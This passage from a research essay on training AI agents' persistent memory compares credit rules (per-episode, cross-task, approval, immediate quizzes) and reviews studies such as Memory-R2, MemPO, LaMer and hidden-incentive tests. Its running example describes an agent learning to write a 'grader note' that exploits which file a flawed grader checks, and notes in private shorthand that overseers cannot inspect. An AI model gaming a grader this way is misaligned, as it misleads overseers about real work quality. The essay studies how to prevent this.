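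*Memory-R2* does not report a run with the local branch alone in either its main or its additional ablations. Its goal was fair credit rather than safety, and it kept the global branch so that the model would learn from the whole run. The published results therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of withholding cross-task credit, which would require comparing the full method with the local branch alone.

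A model can learn to write notes for a reader model that isn't being trained. With GPT-OSS-120B as the fixed reader, training the writer raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7. This supports the option of using separate models for writing and reading.

### A test has to cover the older notes too

If a developer trains on the local branch alone, the quiz after session 5 covers only session 5, so the model isn't penalized for deleting its notes from session 1. The size penalty even rewards the deletion when the store is over budget. For example, suppose there are five sessions of 10,000 tokens each and a budget of 20 percent, which allows a store of 10,000 tokens. If the store holds 12,000, the excess is 2,000 out of 50,000, or 0.04, and the penalty is 0.012. Deleting 2,000 tokens of old notes removes the penalty without lowering the quiz score.

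The global branch doesn't fix this, at least as the formulas are written. If the model deletes a session-1 fact during session 5, the final memory scores worse on the questions about session 1. But that lower score trains the session-1 actions, which wrote the fact correctly, instead of the deletion. The manager's prompt is mostly what protects old facts in *Memory-R2*, since it forbids removing a fact unless a new one contradicts it.

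This gap is serious because training seems to help most with editing. Training only the manager gave an F1 of 45.34, while training only the extractor gave 28.30. The paper concludes that fact extraction suffers more when left untrained, but F1 fell much further when the manager was left untrained.

A simple remedy would be to quiz the model after each session on all sessions so far, and to credit each session's actions with the resulting change in the score. A needless deletion would then lower the score of the session in which it happened. No later session has to run, so this is still an immediate test. *TrustMem*'s preservation score has a similar purpose. For an agent that repairs software, the trainer could keep a few questions from each earlier task and ask them again whenever the agent edits the note they came from.

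### Using the model's own confidence

Writing a quiz takes work, so some methods test the memory on the task itself, for which training already has an answer. *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents that rewrite a running memory at every step and then continue from that memory and the latest result. For each rewrite, the training code computes the probability that the model would give the correct final answer if it had only the question and that memory. Every token gets credit for the whole run, and the memory tokens also get credit for this probability.

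Each test task combined two to ten questions. Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 37.6 for their agents, compared with 30.5 for agents that trained on the final score alone and kept their full history. The gap was small on tasks with two questions (56.5 versus 54.6) and much larger on tasks with ten (24.2 versus 11.0).

The measure can blame a note for somebody else's mistake. If a search tool returns a false fact and the agent records it faithfully, the memory lowers the chance of a right answer even though the agent did its job. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, therefore score the change from the previous memory, with everything else held the same:

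$$\Delta_t = S(H_t, m_t, z^*) - S(H_t, m_{t-1}, z^*)$$

$S$ is the average log-probability the model assigns to the correct outcome $z^*$ given the situation $H_t$ and the memory. A second check estimates whether the model would have been more likely to write this memory had it known the correct outcome, and the credit shrinks when the two checks disagree. To test this, the team planted false search results and kept the memories faithful to them. Those memories received 0.42 times as much blame as under MemPO. Average F1 on the bundled questions rose from 37.6 to 40.2.

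But the method passes credit backwards as well. Some notes pay off only after later observations arrive, so Yan and colleagues optionally smooth the memory credit $A_t$ along the run:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \alpha A_t + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{A}_{t+1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much of its own credit a write keeps, and is unrelated to the memory budget in Memory-R2. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a write gets half of its own credit, a quarter of the next write's and an eighth of the one after that. This is the same as the between-task discount, with $g = 1 - \alpha$. Within one search task, the discount is compatible with per-episode credit. If each step were a separate task, the discount would create cross-task credit, even though every score in the sum came from an immediate test.

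In the ablations, removing both the smoothing and a rule against giving negative credit to memories from successful runs cut the advantage over MemPO from 4.8 points to 3.3 on a 4-billion-parameter model and from 4.7 to 3.0 on a 7-billion-parameter one. The smoothing accounts for an unknown part of that loss.

InfoMem computes information gain only for the final memory, and only in runs that reached the right answer, because a failed run may have failed for reasons unrelated to memory. It gives every token in the run the same credit, so it rewards useful and wasted memory updates equally. Han and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 examples. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of memory for long dialogues, the model answered 12.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 10.0 percent after training on the final answer alone. The improvement is small and both scores are low,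 so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do with a capable agent.

All three signals are finer-grained versions of the task's own reward. This causes no trouble within one task, but a developer who applied the method across tasks, replacing $z^*$ with task B's correct answer, would be rewarding the writer of a note in task A according to a forecast of the score on B.

### Filling in the blanks

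*MemTrain* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes its questions from ordinary text. It joins about 150 Wikipedia passages into one long document, picks a name or number in one passage and masks it everywhere. The model reads the document in chunks of about 5,000 tokens and keeps a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. At the end, it has to work out the masked name or number from its memory alone.

That final test says nothing about details that the masked word didn't depend on, so the team added a recall quiz. The training code picks a memory from partway through the run and a chunk that the model read before it, masks a word in that chunk, and has the model restore the word with the help of the memory. The reward for a run combines the two:

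$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{final word right}] + \frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}[\text{recall attempt } j \text{ right}]$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a run that gets the final word and six of eight recall attempts right receives a reward of 1.375, and a run with the same recall score but the wrong final word receives 0.375. The quiz covers an earlier chunk, so it penalizes a model for losing old information. However, Li and colleagues give every step of the run the same credit, including memory updates made after the one the quiz tested.

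| Average accuracy on long-document questions | 4-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| Masked-word training only | 56.2 | 45.4 |
| Training on the questions themselves | 65.1 | 55.9 |
| Masked-word training, then the questions | 70.3 | 73.5 |

The untrained models read each document in one go, while the trained ones read it in chunks with a memory, so part of the first jump may come from the change of procedure. In the more informative middle rows, masked-word training alone, which never uses the later questions, came within 9 to 11 points of training on the questions directly. It also made the later training more effective. This is encouraging for a developer who can't use later rewards, but the masked-word runs still counted the final word and didn't test the recall quiz by itself.

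Two older designs kept the task's learning signal out of the memory. In 2018, Wayne, Hung and colleagues at DeepMind presented MERLIN, an agent for 3D virtual worlds. One network compressed what the agent saw into a vector, stored it and learned by reconstructing the agent's observations. A second network read the memory and learned from reward, and a stop-gradient kept its learning signal from reaching the first network. MERLIN solved memory tasks, including a card-matching game, that agents whose memory learned only from reward could not solve. But the memory network was also trained to predict the remaining reward in the episode, so later reward still shaped what it stored.

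The Compressive Transformer, which Rae, Potapenko and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a language model that compresses its oldest memories instead of dropping them. The compressor was trained only to preserve what the model's attention would have retrieved from the original memories, and its errors were not used to train the rest of the model. In the team's comparison, this local loss gave better text prediction than training the same compressor on prediction error, whose gradient has to travel back over long stretches of text.

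The two results, both from vector memory, suggest that a faithful record can be useful later even when training doesn't reward that use. They don't show that such a record is the best kind when space is short and most of what the agent saw is irrelevant.

### Scores from a rubric

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemReader*, come closest to training a lasting memory on judgement alone. Their 4-billion-parameter model reads a conversation and decides whether to store something, search older memories to clear up a reference, hold an incomplete item until later, or ignore what it read. The reward has four parts:

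- a check that the output has the required format;
- a comparison of the model's actions with those of a teacher model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with the heaviest penalty for storing something that should have been left out;
- a language-model judge's scores for correctness, completeness and freedom from invented content, relative to a reference note;
- a bonus for brevity.

The reward does not use answers to later questions. Training with it raised accuracy from 77.3 to 81.4 percent on LoCoMo and from 80 to 83 percent on LongMemEval, compared with the same model trained only to imitate the teacher.

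MemReader still isn't approval-only training in the sense of MONA. Its model does none of the tasks that the notes serve. Its objective also sums discounted rewards over the turns of a conversation, with up to 15 user turns in a training run, so an early decision can earn credit for high judge scores later in the same run, as in ordinary process supervision. A developer could make the training myopic by training each decision only on its own turn's score.

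The teacher also limits what the model can learn. The judge compares each note with the teacher's reference, so the model gets no reward for recording something important that the teacher missed. The same limit keeps the model from being rewarded for grader notes, as long as the teacher wouldn't have written one.

Kang and colleagues also tried training on pairs of notes, one marked better than the other. This worked poorly because, once the model was reasonably good, the two notes usually differed only in small ways, and the learning signal faded early. Comparing groups of notes by their scores worked better. An approver who ranks several notes from the same finished task may have the same problem.

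Their results show that a system can do better on an immediate test but worse on later questions. On HaluMem, a benchmark that checks memories for invented and missing content, the trained model scored 98.2 for extracting the right memories, compared with 79.7 for MemOS, an existing memory system. But the trained model answered only 57.0 percent of the later questions correctly, while MemOS answered 67.2 percent. The researchers suggest that the way a system retrieves memories and answers from them may explain the gap.

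### When a quiz stands in for later reward

Whether a quiz reintroduces cross-task credit depends mainly on where its questions come from. Suppose the two notes in the running example are each scored with a ten-question quiz, and credit equals a tenth of the share of right answers, minus 0.02 for writing. In one version, someone writes the questions from the record of task A. In the other, a developer writes questions about the facts that past agents used when they scored well in tasks like B.

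| Source of the questions | Useful note: right answers | Net credit | Grader note: right answers | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work done in A | 8 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Facts that helped past agents score in B | 3 | +0.01 | 6 | +0.04 |

Nobody runs task B in either version. In the second, B's reward still determines what the agent learns to write down, because agents that knew which file the grader reads scored well on B, and the developer wrote test questions about which file that is. Training an approver on old notes and the rewards that followed them is the same mistake.

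The answer key matters as much. The frozen model that brought the hack back in MONA's loan experiment was in effect a quiz with one question, "Should the lender approve this?" Nationality always predicted the answer in the key, so a summary that leaked nationality passed. The questions in LoCoMo have answers that anyone can check against the conversation, so a note can help the reader answer them only by containing the right fact. A developer loses this protection by asking what to do instead of what happened and scoring the reply with the reward that the developer doesn't trust.

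It also matters which model answers. A frozen reader can't adapt to the writer. When the model in training scores its own notes, as in MemPO, HiMPO, InfoMem and MemTrain, the writer and reader change together, and a note could score well because the model has learned to read its own shorthand. Such notes would be harder for a person to inspect and for an approver to judge. None of these four methods tests for this.

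Finally, if the score depends on what the agent does after writing a note, the agent can raise that score by acting on the note later.

| Signal | Source of the questions | Who answers | Can the agent's later conduct change the score? | Does the method also credit the final outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-R2*, local branch | Benchmark writers, in advance | Frozen separate model | No | Yes, through the global branch |
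| *Memory-R2*, global branch | Benchmark writers, in advance | Frozen separate model | Yes, later sessions edit the memory | It is the final outcome |
| MemPO, memory reward | The task itself | Model in training | No | Yes |
| HiMPO, memory reward | The task itself | Model in training | Yes, with smoothing | Yes |
| InfoMem, information gain | The task itself | Model in training | Yes, only the final memory counts | Yes |
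| MemTrain, recall quiz | Random masking | Model in training | Only in how it answers | Yes |
| MemReader, judge's score | A teacher model's reference notes | Nobody, a judge compares | Yes, over the turns of one run | No |

Approval scores range from an overseer's own judgement to real outcomes, and MemReader's judge is near the judgement end. It resembles a forecast that the overseer delegates to a better-informed party, and nobody acts on the note. The recall quiz in MemTrain and the compressor's loss in the Compressive Transformer are harder to place, because they measure whether the memory is faithful, not whether it will be useful. Memory-R2's local branch is closer to the outcome end, because a frozen model uses the note as a later reader would. It differs from the test that failed on the loan applications only in having a fixed answer key. MemPO, HiMPO and InfoMem simulate the outcome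 directly by estimating how likely the agent is to get the task right.

In the running example, a developer could have a model write quiz questions from the record of task A before task B exists. That model shouldn't see the agent's note, or the agent could influence the questions through its wording. The agent shouldn't see the questions, or it would store only the ten answers. A frozen reader would answer the questions with and without the note, and the developer would credit the difference in score to the write tokens.

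Even then, someone has to choose which facts in the record to ask about. A record of dozens of turns contains hundreds of facts, and a quiz that samples them evenly rewards a note as much for listing file sizes as for explaining why a fix failed. It would also reward the grader note in proportion to how often the grader came up during A. Choosing questions about what a later engineer will need requires a prediction from an overseer who understands the work.

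## Measuring the capability lost

An agent may write worse notes if training rewards them for approval or immediate test results instead of their effect on later tasks. A developer can measure the loss by training copies of one agent under different credit rules and comparing their performance on later tasks.

Let $P_X$ be the average score on later tasks of an agent that trained under rule $X$ and reads its own notes. The cost of the rule is

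$$\text{Cost}(X) = P_{\text{cross}} - P_X$$

where $P_{\text{cross}}$ is the score under full cross-task credit. A rule can't cost much if memory hardly helps, so the share of memory's value that the rule gives up is also worth computing:

$$\text{Share}(X) = \frac{P_{\text{cross}} - P_X}{P_{\text{cross}} - P_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{none}}$ is the score of an agent with no memory. If agents score 60 with cross-task credit, 57 with approval and 50 with no memory, approval loses 3 of the 10 points that memory adds with cross-task credit, or 30 percent.

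### A fair comparison

A full comparison trains five agents:

| Agent | What trains the tokens of a note written in task A |
|---|---|
| Cross-task credit | Rewards from A and from later tasks |
| Per-episode credit | A's reward |
| Approval only | A's reward and an overseer's score, nothing from later tasks |
| Immediate tests only | A's reward and a test score, nothing from later tasks |
| No training of writes | Nothing, because a mask removes these tokens from the update |

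In all five, B's reward trains the agent's work in B, including its reading of notes. If only some agents practised reading notes, a low score could come from poor reading instead of poor notes.

The memory format has to stay fixed because it can matter more than the credit rule. In the LaMer experiments, Jiang and colleagues varied what an agent carried from one attempt to the next. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent succeeded 34.8 percent of the time when it carried the raw record of earlier attempts and 56.4 percent when it carried only its written reflections. That 21.6-point difference is nearly twice LaMer's 11.8-point lead over the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Chen and colleagues likewise observe that the length of task an agent can complete is often limited more by the software around the model than by the model itself.

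The agents being compared also need equal compute. Jiang and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning 24 independent attempts at each task and LaMer eight sequences of up to three attempts. LaMer's training still took about twice as long because the attempts in a sequence have to run one after another. Approval and immediate tests require another model to read every note or answer questions from it, and the comparison should count those calls too.

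The test tasks should be of different types from the training tasks. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model to write instructions for another agent and split the task types between training and testing. Otherwise the model could have memorized one good set of instructions for each type and repeated it without learning from the agent's record.

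Training can improve an agent's general ability along with its notes. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had models write a short reflection after failing a problem and then retry it. If the second attempt succeeded, training rewarded only the reflection's tokens. The models still improved on first attempts, before writing any reflection. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, first-attempt accuracy rose by about 12 points on average across six models. The extra accuracy from a second attempt rose only from about 4.8 points to 8.6. Comparing only later-task scores would have attributed the whole improvement to the reflections.

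A developer can separate the two effects by giving every agent's notes to the same frozen reader and comparing the reader's scores. This test disadvantages an agent that writes in a style only it reads well, so the developer should also report each agent's score when it uses its own notes.

Some of the difference between agents will be due to chance. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical runs to find out how much results vary. Here, that means training more than one agent under each rule, since agents trained under the same rule can develop different habits.

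### What published studies have compared

Retroformer (Yao et al., 2023) trained a separate model to write reflections and kept the acting model frozen. Newer studies cover parts of the five-way comparison, but none appears to have trained all five agents.

| Study | Credit from later attempts | Credit from the same attempt only | Immediate test only | Untrained writing | Approval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
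| Bensal and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues (LaMer) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues (ORBIT) | Yes | No | No | Yes, as a transcript | No |
| Xiao and colleagues (MR-Search) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shalev and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by replay | Yes | No |

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method called ORBIT in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. The agent plays a game three times, and its reward is the number of wins. It writes no separate notes because the transcript of its earlier attempts stays in its context. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper, and tested it on two new ones, a maze and the code-guessing game Mastermind. They trained a comparison agent on the same games but rewarded it for single attempts.

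Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, ran the closest test of removing credit for later effects. Their MR-Search agent answers a question using a search engine, reflects on the attempt and answers again, and they score every answer during training. In one version, they set the discount between attempts to 0, so each attempt got credit only for its own answer. The agent could still see its earlier attempts during training.

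| Test | With credit from later attempts | Without | Gap | How the second agent trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-Search, average over seven question sets | 46.0 | 43.8 | 2.2 | On sequences, with the discount at 0 |
| LaMer, Sokoban | 55.9 | 47.9 | 8.0 | On single attempts, with memory added for the test |
| LaMer, MineSweeper | 74.4 | 60.4 | 14.0 | Same |
| LaMer, WebShop (a simulated online store) | 89.1 | 74.0 | 15.1 | Same |
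| ORBIT, third attempt at the maze | 55 | 45 | 10 | On single attempts |
| ORBIT, third attempt at Mastermind | 59 | 21 | 38 | On single attempts |

The gaps for LaMer and ORBIT overstate the capability lost by withholding credit, because the second agent also had no practice in using its earlier attempts. On Mastermind, it scored 21 percent, below the untrained model's 27 percent. Jiang and colleagues also varied LaMer's discount between attempts. A discount of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, while 0.9 worked best on MineSweeper. Full credit therefore isn't always the strongest reference, and a developer should tune the discount before calculating the loss. Their discussion of this experiment gives no result for a discount of 0.

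The gap in MR-Search comes from credit alone. It is small, but so was the benefit of training on sequences. Search-R1, an earlier method that trains on single attempts, scored 43.5 in the same comparison. Sequence training added 2.5 points with credit and 0.3 without it, so withholding credit gave up nearly 90 percent of the gain. The total gain may have been so small partly because a search agent never learns whether its first answer was wrong, whereas the agents in LaMer and ORBIT can see that they lost.

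Even the 2.2-point drop is uncertain. The score fell on all seven question sets, by 0.9 to 2.8 points, but Xiao and colleagues report Search-R1's average as 42.1 in their main results and 43.5 in the ablation, a 1.4-point difference for the same method. The choice of algorithm mattered more than credit from later attempts. When the team kept that credit but trained with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic, the average fell to 42.0.

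Results from one environment may not carry over to another. In *R³L* (2026), which also trains agents to reflect and retry, a 7-billion-parameter model's second attempt earned more reward than its first in 73.9 percent of cases on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in 36.5 percent on WebShop. *R³L* also reports that a model's ability to reflect can degrade during training, and adds supervised examples of successful corrections to prevent this. An agent trained with its write tokens masked could therefore write worse notes than the model it started from.

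All these agents except those of Shalev and colleagues repeat the same task. A reflection on a failed maze helps most when the agent tries the same maze again, so these gaps may overstate how much a note helps on a different task. Shalev and colleagues used new tasks each time. One model, the actor, attempts a batch of three or five tasks, and another, the reflector, reads the record and rewrites the actor's instructions for the next batch. Training scores the new instructions by replaying the old batch with them, so the reflector is never trained on rewards from the next batch.

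The trained reflector beat an untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons on kinds of tasks it hadn't trained on. Each score is for the best of ten successive sets of instructions.

| Average over six kinds of tasks | Batches of three | Batches of five |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Untrained reflector | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| Trained reflector | 37.7 | 39.9 |

Picking the best of ten inflates the gain over the initial instructions, but it affects the two reflectors alike. The evidence for training varies in strength. With batches of five, on tasks of placing two objects, the trained reflector led 41.2 percent to 28.3, a gap of more than four standard errors by a rough calculation from the spread over ten runs. With batches of three, on tasks of cooling an object, it led 49.2 percent to 42.4, a gap of only about 1.4 standard errors. Those ten runs used the same trained reflector,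 so the spread doesn't include differences between training runs.

Shalev and colleagues showed that a model can learn to write useful instructions without being rewarded for results on later tasks. They didn't also train a reflector on results from the next batch, so their experiment doesn't measure how much capability is lost without that reward. Memory-R2's ablation doesn't measure this either, because it removed the immediate test and kept the later score.

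Replay is also a risky replacement for later reward. If a developer replays task A with the grader note in memory, the agent can raise its score by satisfying the grader's check on a single file. The note then earns reward without any contribution from B, because the replay uses the same flawed grader.

### Real performance and measured reward

The measured loss in capability also depends on which score the developer compares. In the running example, an agent with cross-task credit learns to write the grader note, which earns the highest reward in B without improving the work. Suppose the true quality of the work is 0.50 without a note and 0.80 with the useful note, and the approver and the quiz writer do their jobs well.

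| Training | Note it learns to write | Measured reward in B | True quality of B | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task credit | Grader note | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-episode credit | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Approval only | Useful note | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Immediate tests only | Useful note | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

Approval improved the work by 0.30 but lowered the reward by 0.15, so a developer who looked only at the reward would wrongly conclude that approval had reduced capability. If the grader has no weakness to exploit, cross-task credit also teaches the useful note. Approval then at best matches cross-task credit, and the work is 0.30 worse under per-episode credit. If the overseer also undervalues the useful note, the work is worse under approval than under cross-task credit too.

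Studies of memory mostly use tasks with results that are hard to fake, such as solving a maze or matching a known answer. Lin and colleagues also ignore the games' own points for partial progress, partly to prevent reward hacking. The performance gaps in these studies are therefore probably real losses of ability, but they don't show how much of an agent's advantage from cross-task credit would come from hacking a weaker grader. MONA's test-writing experiment covers that case. The agents without credit for later steps did better work in it, though MONA still predicts some loss of performance in general.

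A developer therefore needs a second score that training never uses. For the repository in the example, it could come from hidden tests or from engineers who review a sample of finished tasks. The drop in that score is the capability lost. The difference between this drop and the drop in measured reward is the part of the reward that never reflected real performance.

### Exploration

Exploration is the hard case for per-episode credit, because the agent gives up reward now to learn something it can use later. Suppose that before writing its note in task A, the agent runs the full test suite several times to find out which tests fail at random. This lowers A's reward by 0.05, and a warning in the note raises B's reward by 0.20. The net credit for the extra test runs is $-0.05 + 0.20g$, which is positive only when the between-task discount $g$ is above 0.25. The threshold for the useful note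 is about 0.067, so a developer who lowers the discount would stop rewarding the extra test runs long before the note.

LaMer's results fit this pattern of early sacrifice. The table compares it with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method in the study, without memory.

| Agent | Success on first attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
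| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, where the agent can't see everything at the start, LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but overtook it by the second. On Sokoban, where the agent sees the whole board, LaMer did no worse on the first attempt. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's attempts at the same task varied more than the ordinary agent's. *MAGE* applies LaMer's approach to games against other agents, where what an agent learns about an opponent in one game helps only in the next.

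Xiao and colleagues tested an even stronger incentive to explore, based on a 2018 proposal by Stadie and colleagues. They ignored the agent's answers in the first two of four attempts, so those attempts earned credit only through their effects on later ones, the reverse of per-episode credit. This raised the score from 41.3 to 43.2 on ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, but lowered it by 0.3 to 4.2 points on the seven easier sets.

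Ordinary training can also teach some exploration. Lin and colleagues counted how many situations an agent met for the first time on its second attempt, after failing the first. The untrained model averaged 1.64, the agent trained with ordinary rewards 4.11 and the ORBIT agent 4.69. Ordinary rewards thus produced about four-fifths of the ORBIT agent's increase over the untrained model, perhaps because an agent also has to explore within one attempt to win a game it can't fully see. Per-episode credit still rewards exploration that helps within the current task, so the loss is limited to exploration that helps only afterwards.

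Approving the finished note doesn't restore those probes, because the approver's score applies only to the write tokens and the repeated test runs still carry a 0.05 penalty. The developer could have the overseer approve each probe when the agent proposes it. That is easy when the purpose is plain, as with rerunning the tests to find unreliable ones. It is harder when the agent would have to try something odd to learn why it matters, since an overseer who can't foresee the benefit won't approve it.

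### Blocking gradients inside one model

Researchers have measured the value of preparing for the future at a much smaller scale, between tokens in a text. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes intermediate results at each position that later positions can use. In ordinary training, the gradient from the prediction error on a later token flows back into those earlier results, so the model can learn to compute something at one position that becomes useful only several words later.

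Wu, Morris and Levine blocked this path in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). Under their myopic training scheme, the error on a token trains the computation at its own position but not the results it reads from earlier ones. The difference in prediction error between this model and an ordinary one, the loss gap, shows how much the model gained from preparing:

$$\text{loss gap} = L_{\text{blocked}} - L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

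A model's results at earlier tokens could help with later ones for two reasons. Under pre-caching, the model does extra work now that helps only later tokens. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the results that help with the present token also happen to help later, so myopic training loses little capability. In experiments, transformers did pre-cache when they couldn't solve a task otherwise. On ordinary text, small models the size of GPT-2 pre-cached much less, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, while larger models showed more signs of pre-caching.

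Later work also found that preparation depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation early in a text contains about what it will write later. In some settings the computation contained information mainly about the next few tokens, but in tasks that demanded planning it contained comparatively more about distant ones.

Neither experiment involved notes, but the results suggest that many useful notes may be breadcrumbs. An agent that keeps a progress log because it helps to finish a long task leaves a log that also helps the next agent, and per-episode credit fully rewards the log for its use within the task. Withholding cross-task credit would then lose the least capability in long tasks that need written records anyway. The loss may also grow as models become more capable, since larger models prepared more. ORBIT's results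 are consistent with this, since larger models gained most on the third attempt and little on the first, where the 14-billion-parameter version sometimes did worse. But Lin and colleagues didn't train ordinary agents at every size, so their results don't show that the gap widens with model size.

A developer who stores memory as vectors could measure the lost capability in finer steps by letting the gradient cross one task boundary, then two, then more. Each extra boundary is like adding a task to the credit horizon, and the fall in loss measures how much the credit from that task helped.

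### Which notes would suffer most

No experiment has compared how much capability is lost across kinds of notes. The ranking below is an inference from what an overseer or a test can detect when the agent writes the note.

| Kind of note | Example | Expected cost of withholding cross-task credit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The command that runs the tests | Low |
| Procedure | The order of steps for a release | Low to moderate |
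| Compact private format | A shorthand code that only the agent can read | Uncertain, possibly high |
| Finding from a costly probe | Which tests fail at random | High |

The ability to record plain facts should suffer least, because an approver can check the facts against the record of the task and a quiz can test whether a reader recovers them. The nearest evidence is from MemTrain, where masked-word training came fairly close to the results of training on the later questions. Choosing which facts to keep is harder, and that ability would suffer more.

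Procedures are harder to judge because a sequence of steps can look sensible and still fail. The replay experiment suggests that a model can learn to write them without later rewards. In one example, the actor couldn't work out how to cool an object, and the reflector, which had never trained on a cooling task, wrote new instructions to consider the fridge. An overseer would probably approve that advice on sight. The training didn't always carry over to a very different setting. A reflector trained on grid-world games with batches of three did worse than an untrained one on all six kinds of household tasks, while one trained with batches of five did better than the untrained one on four of the six. Shalev and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse rewards, since every candidate can fail on every task in a small batch, and GRPO then learns nothing.

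An agent rewarded for its notes' effects on later tasks might invent a compact private format to fit more into a limited store. An approver would reject such notes, and a frozen reader would fail a quiz on them, so both substitutes would push the agent back towards plain language. That could greatly reduce how much the store can hold, but there is little evidence of this so far. Bensal and colleagues rewarded reflections only for the success of the next attempt and got shorter, clearer text than the untrained models' long, repetitive reflections. The models were small and trained for at most 1,750 steps, so longer training might produce something else. LaMer's agents also scored 0.5 to 6.1 points higher with reflections alone than with reflections plus the full record, which suggests that ordinary prose is already fairly compact. Many developers would accept some loss anyway so that people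 can read and inspect the store.

The loss should be largest for findings from probes that take a lot of work, for the same reasons that exploration is hard to reward. A developer could avoid some of it by making the probe its own task, such as "find out which tests are unreliable and write down the answer". The finding is then the output of the current task, so per-episode credit can reward the work in full, and a grader can check the answer immediately by rerunning the tests. But this covers only the questions that someone thinks to assign. An agent trained with cross-task credit would also learn to investigate questions nobody had thought to ask, and those probes might be the most valuable.

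## Checking for indirect routes from later payoff to memory writing

To measure how much a credit rule hurts performance, a developer has to run agents on later tasks, which produces the scores that the rule keeps away from memory writing. If the developer then keeps whichever agent scored best, later-task payoff has shaped the notes even though no reward formula contains it. An indirect route is any path, other than the reward formula, through which later payoff affects memory writing. Some of these routes are bugs in the training code, and others are ordinary good practice.

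### Learners that change their own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) described the general form of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. In their example, developers score a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. An agent with persistent memory always causes some shift, because a note from task A is part of its input in task B.

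Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise performance, and "revealed" if the algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. With per-episode credit, the incentive to write a grader note is still present, because the note still raises B's reward, but the method is meant to keep it hidden. A change to the training setup can reveal it again without changing the reward.

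A learner may also ignore a revealed incentive because the learner is too weak to exploit it. The team therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that any learner would pursue an incentive it could detect. The main one is the game that Carlsmith retold with gifts to the next day's agent. At each step, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one, which it can't see.

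| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should defect, and an algorithm fails the test if its agents mostly cooperate. In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them shrinks the spread of the other at the next step, which makes it easier to predict.

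Plain gradient training passed both tests. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the discount of 0 stayed the same, but the learners often cooperated when the population was large and $T$ was small.

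Krueger and colleagues traced this to two mechanisms and tested each separately. The first is that the outer loop optimizes reward over more than one step. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward of the last $T$ steps, agents learned to cooperate only when $T$ was above 1. The second is that an agent's behavior is correlated from one step to the next. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so its current score is high, and selection copies it even at $T = 1$.

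Q-learning learned the correlation without any outer loop. The tested agent chose at random 10 percent of the time. If both previous actions were equally common, its average rewards would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat itself, so the averages move toward the rewards for making the same choice twice in a row, which are −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and it still did so when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

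These failures occurred only when the team gave each agent an invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and began the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result therefore shows that a discount of 0 can fail to hide an incentive, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60 percent. Below that level, learners trained this way caused less shift than those trained without it. A small model passing a check on memory writing is therefore poor evidence that a larger one would pass.

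### Swapping contexts between learners

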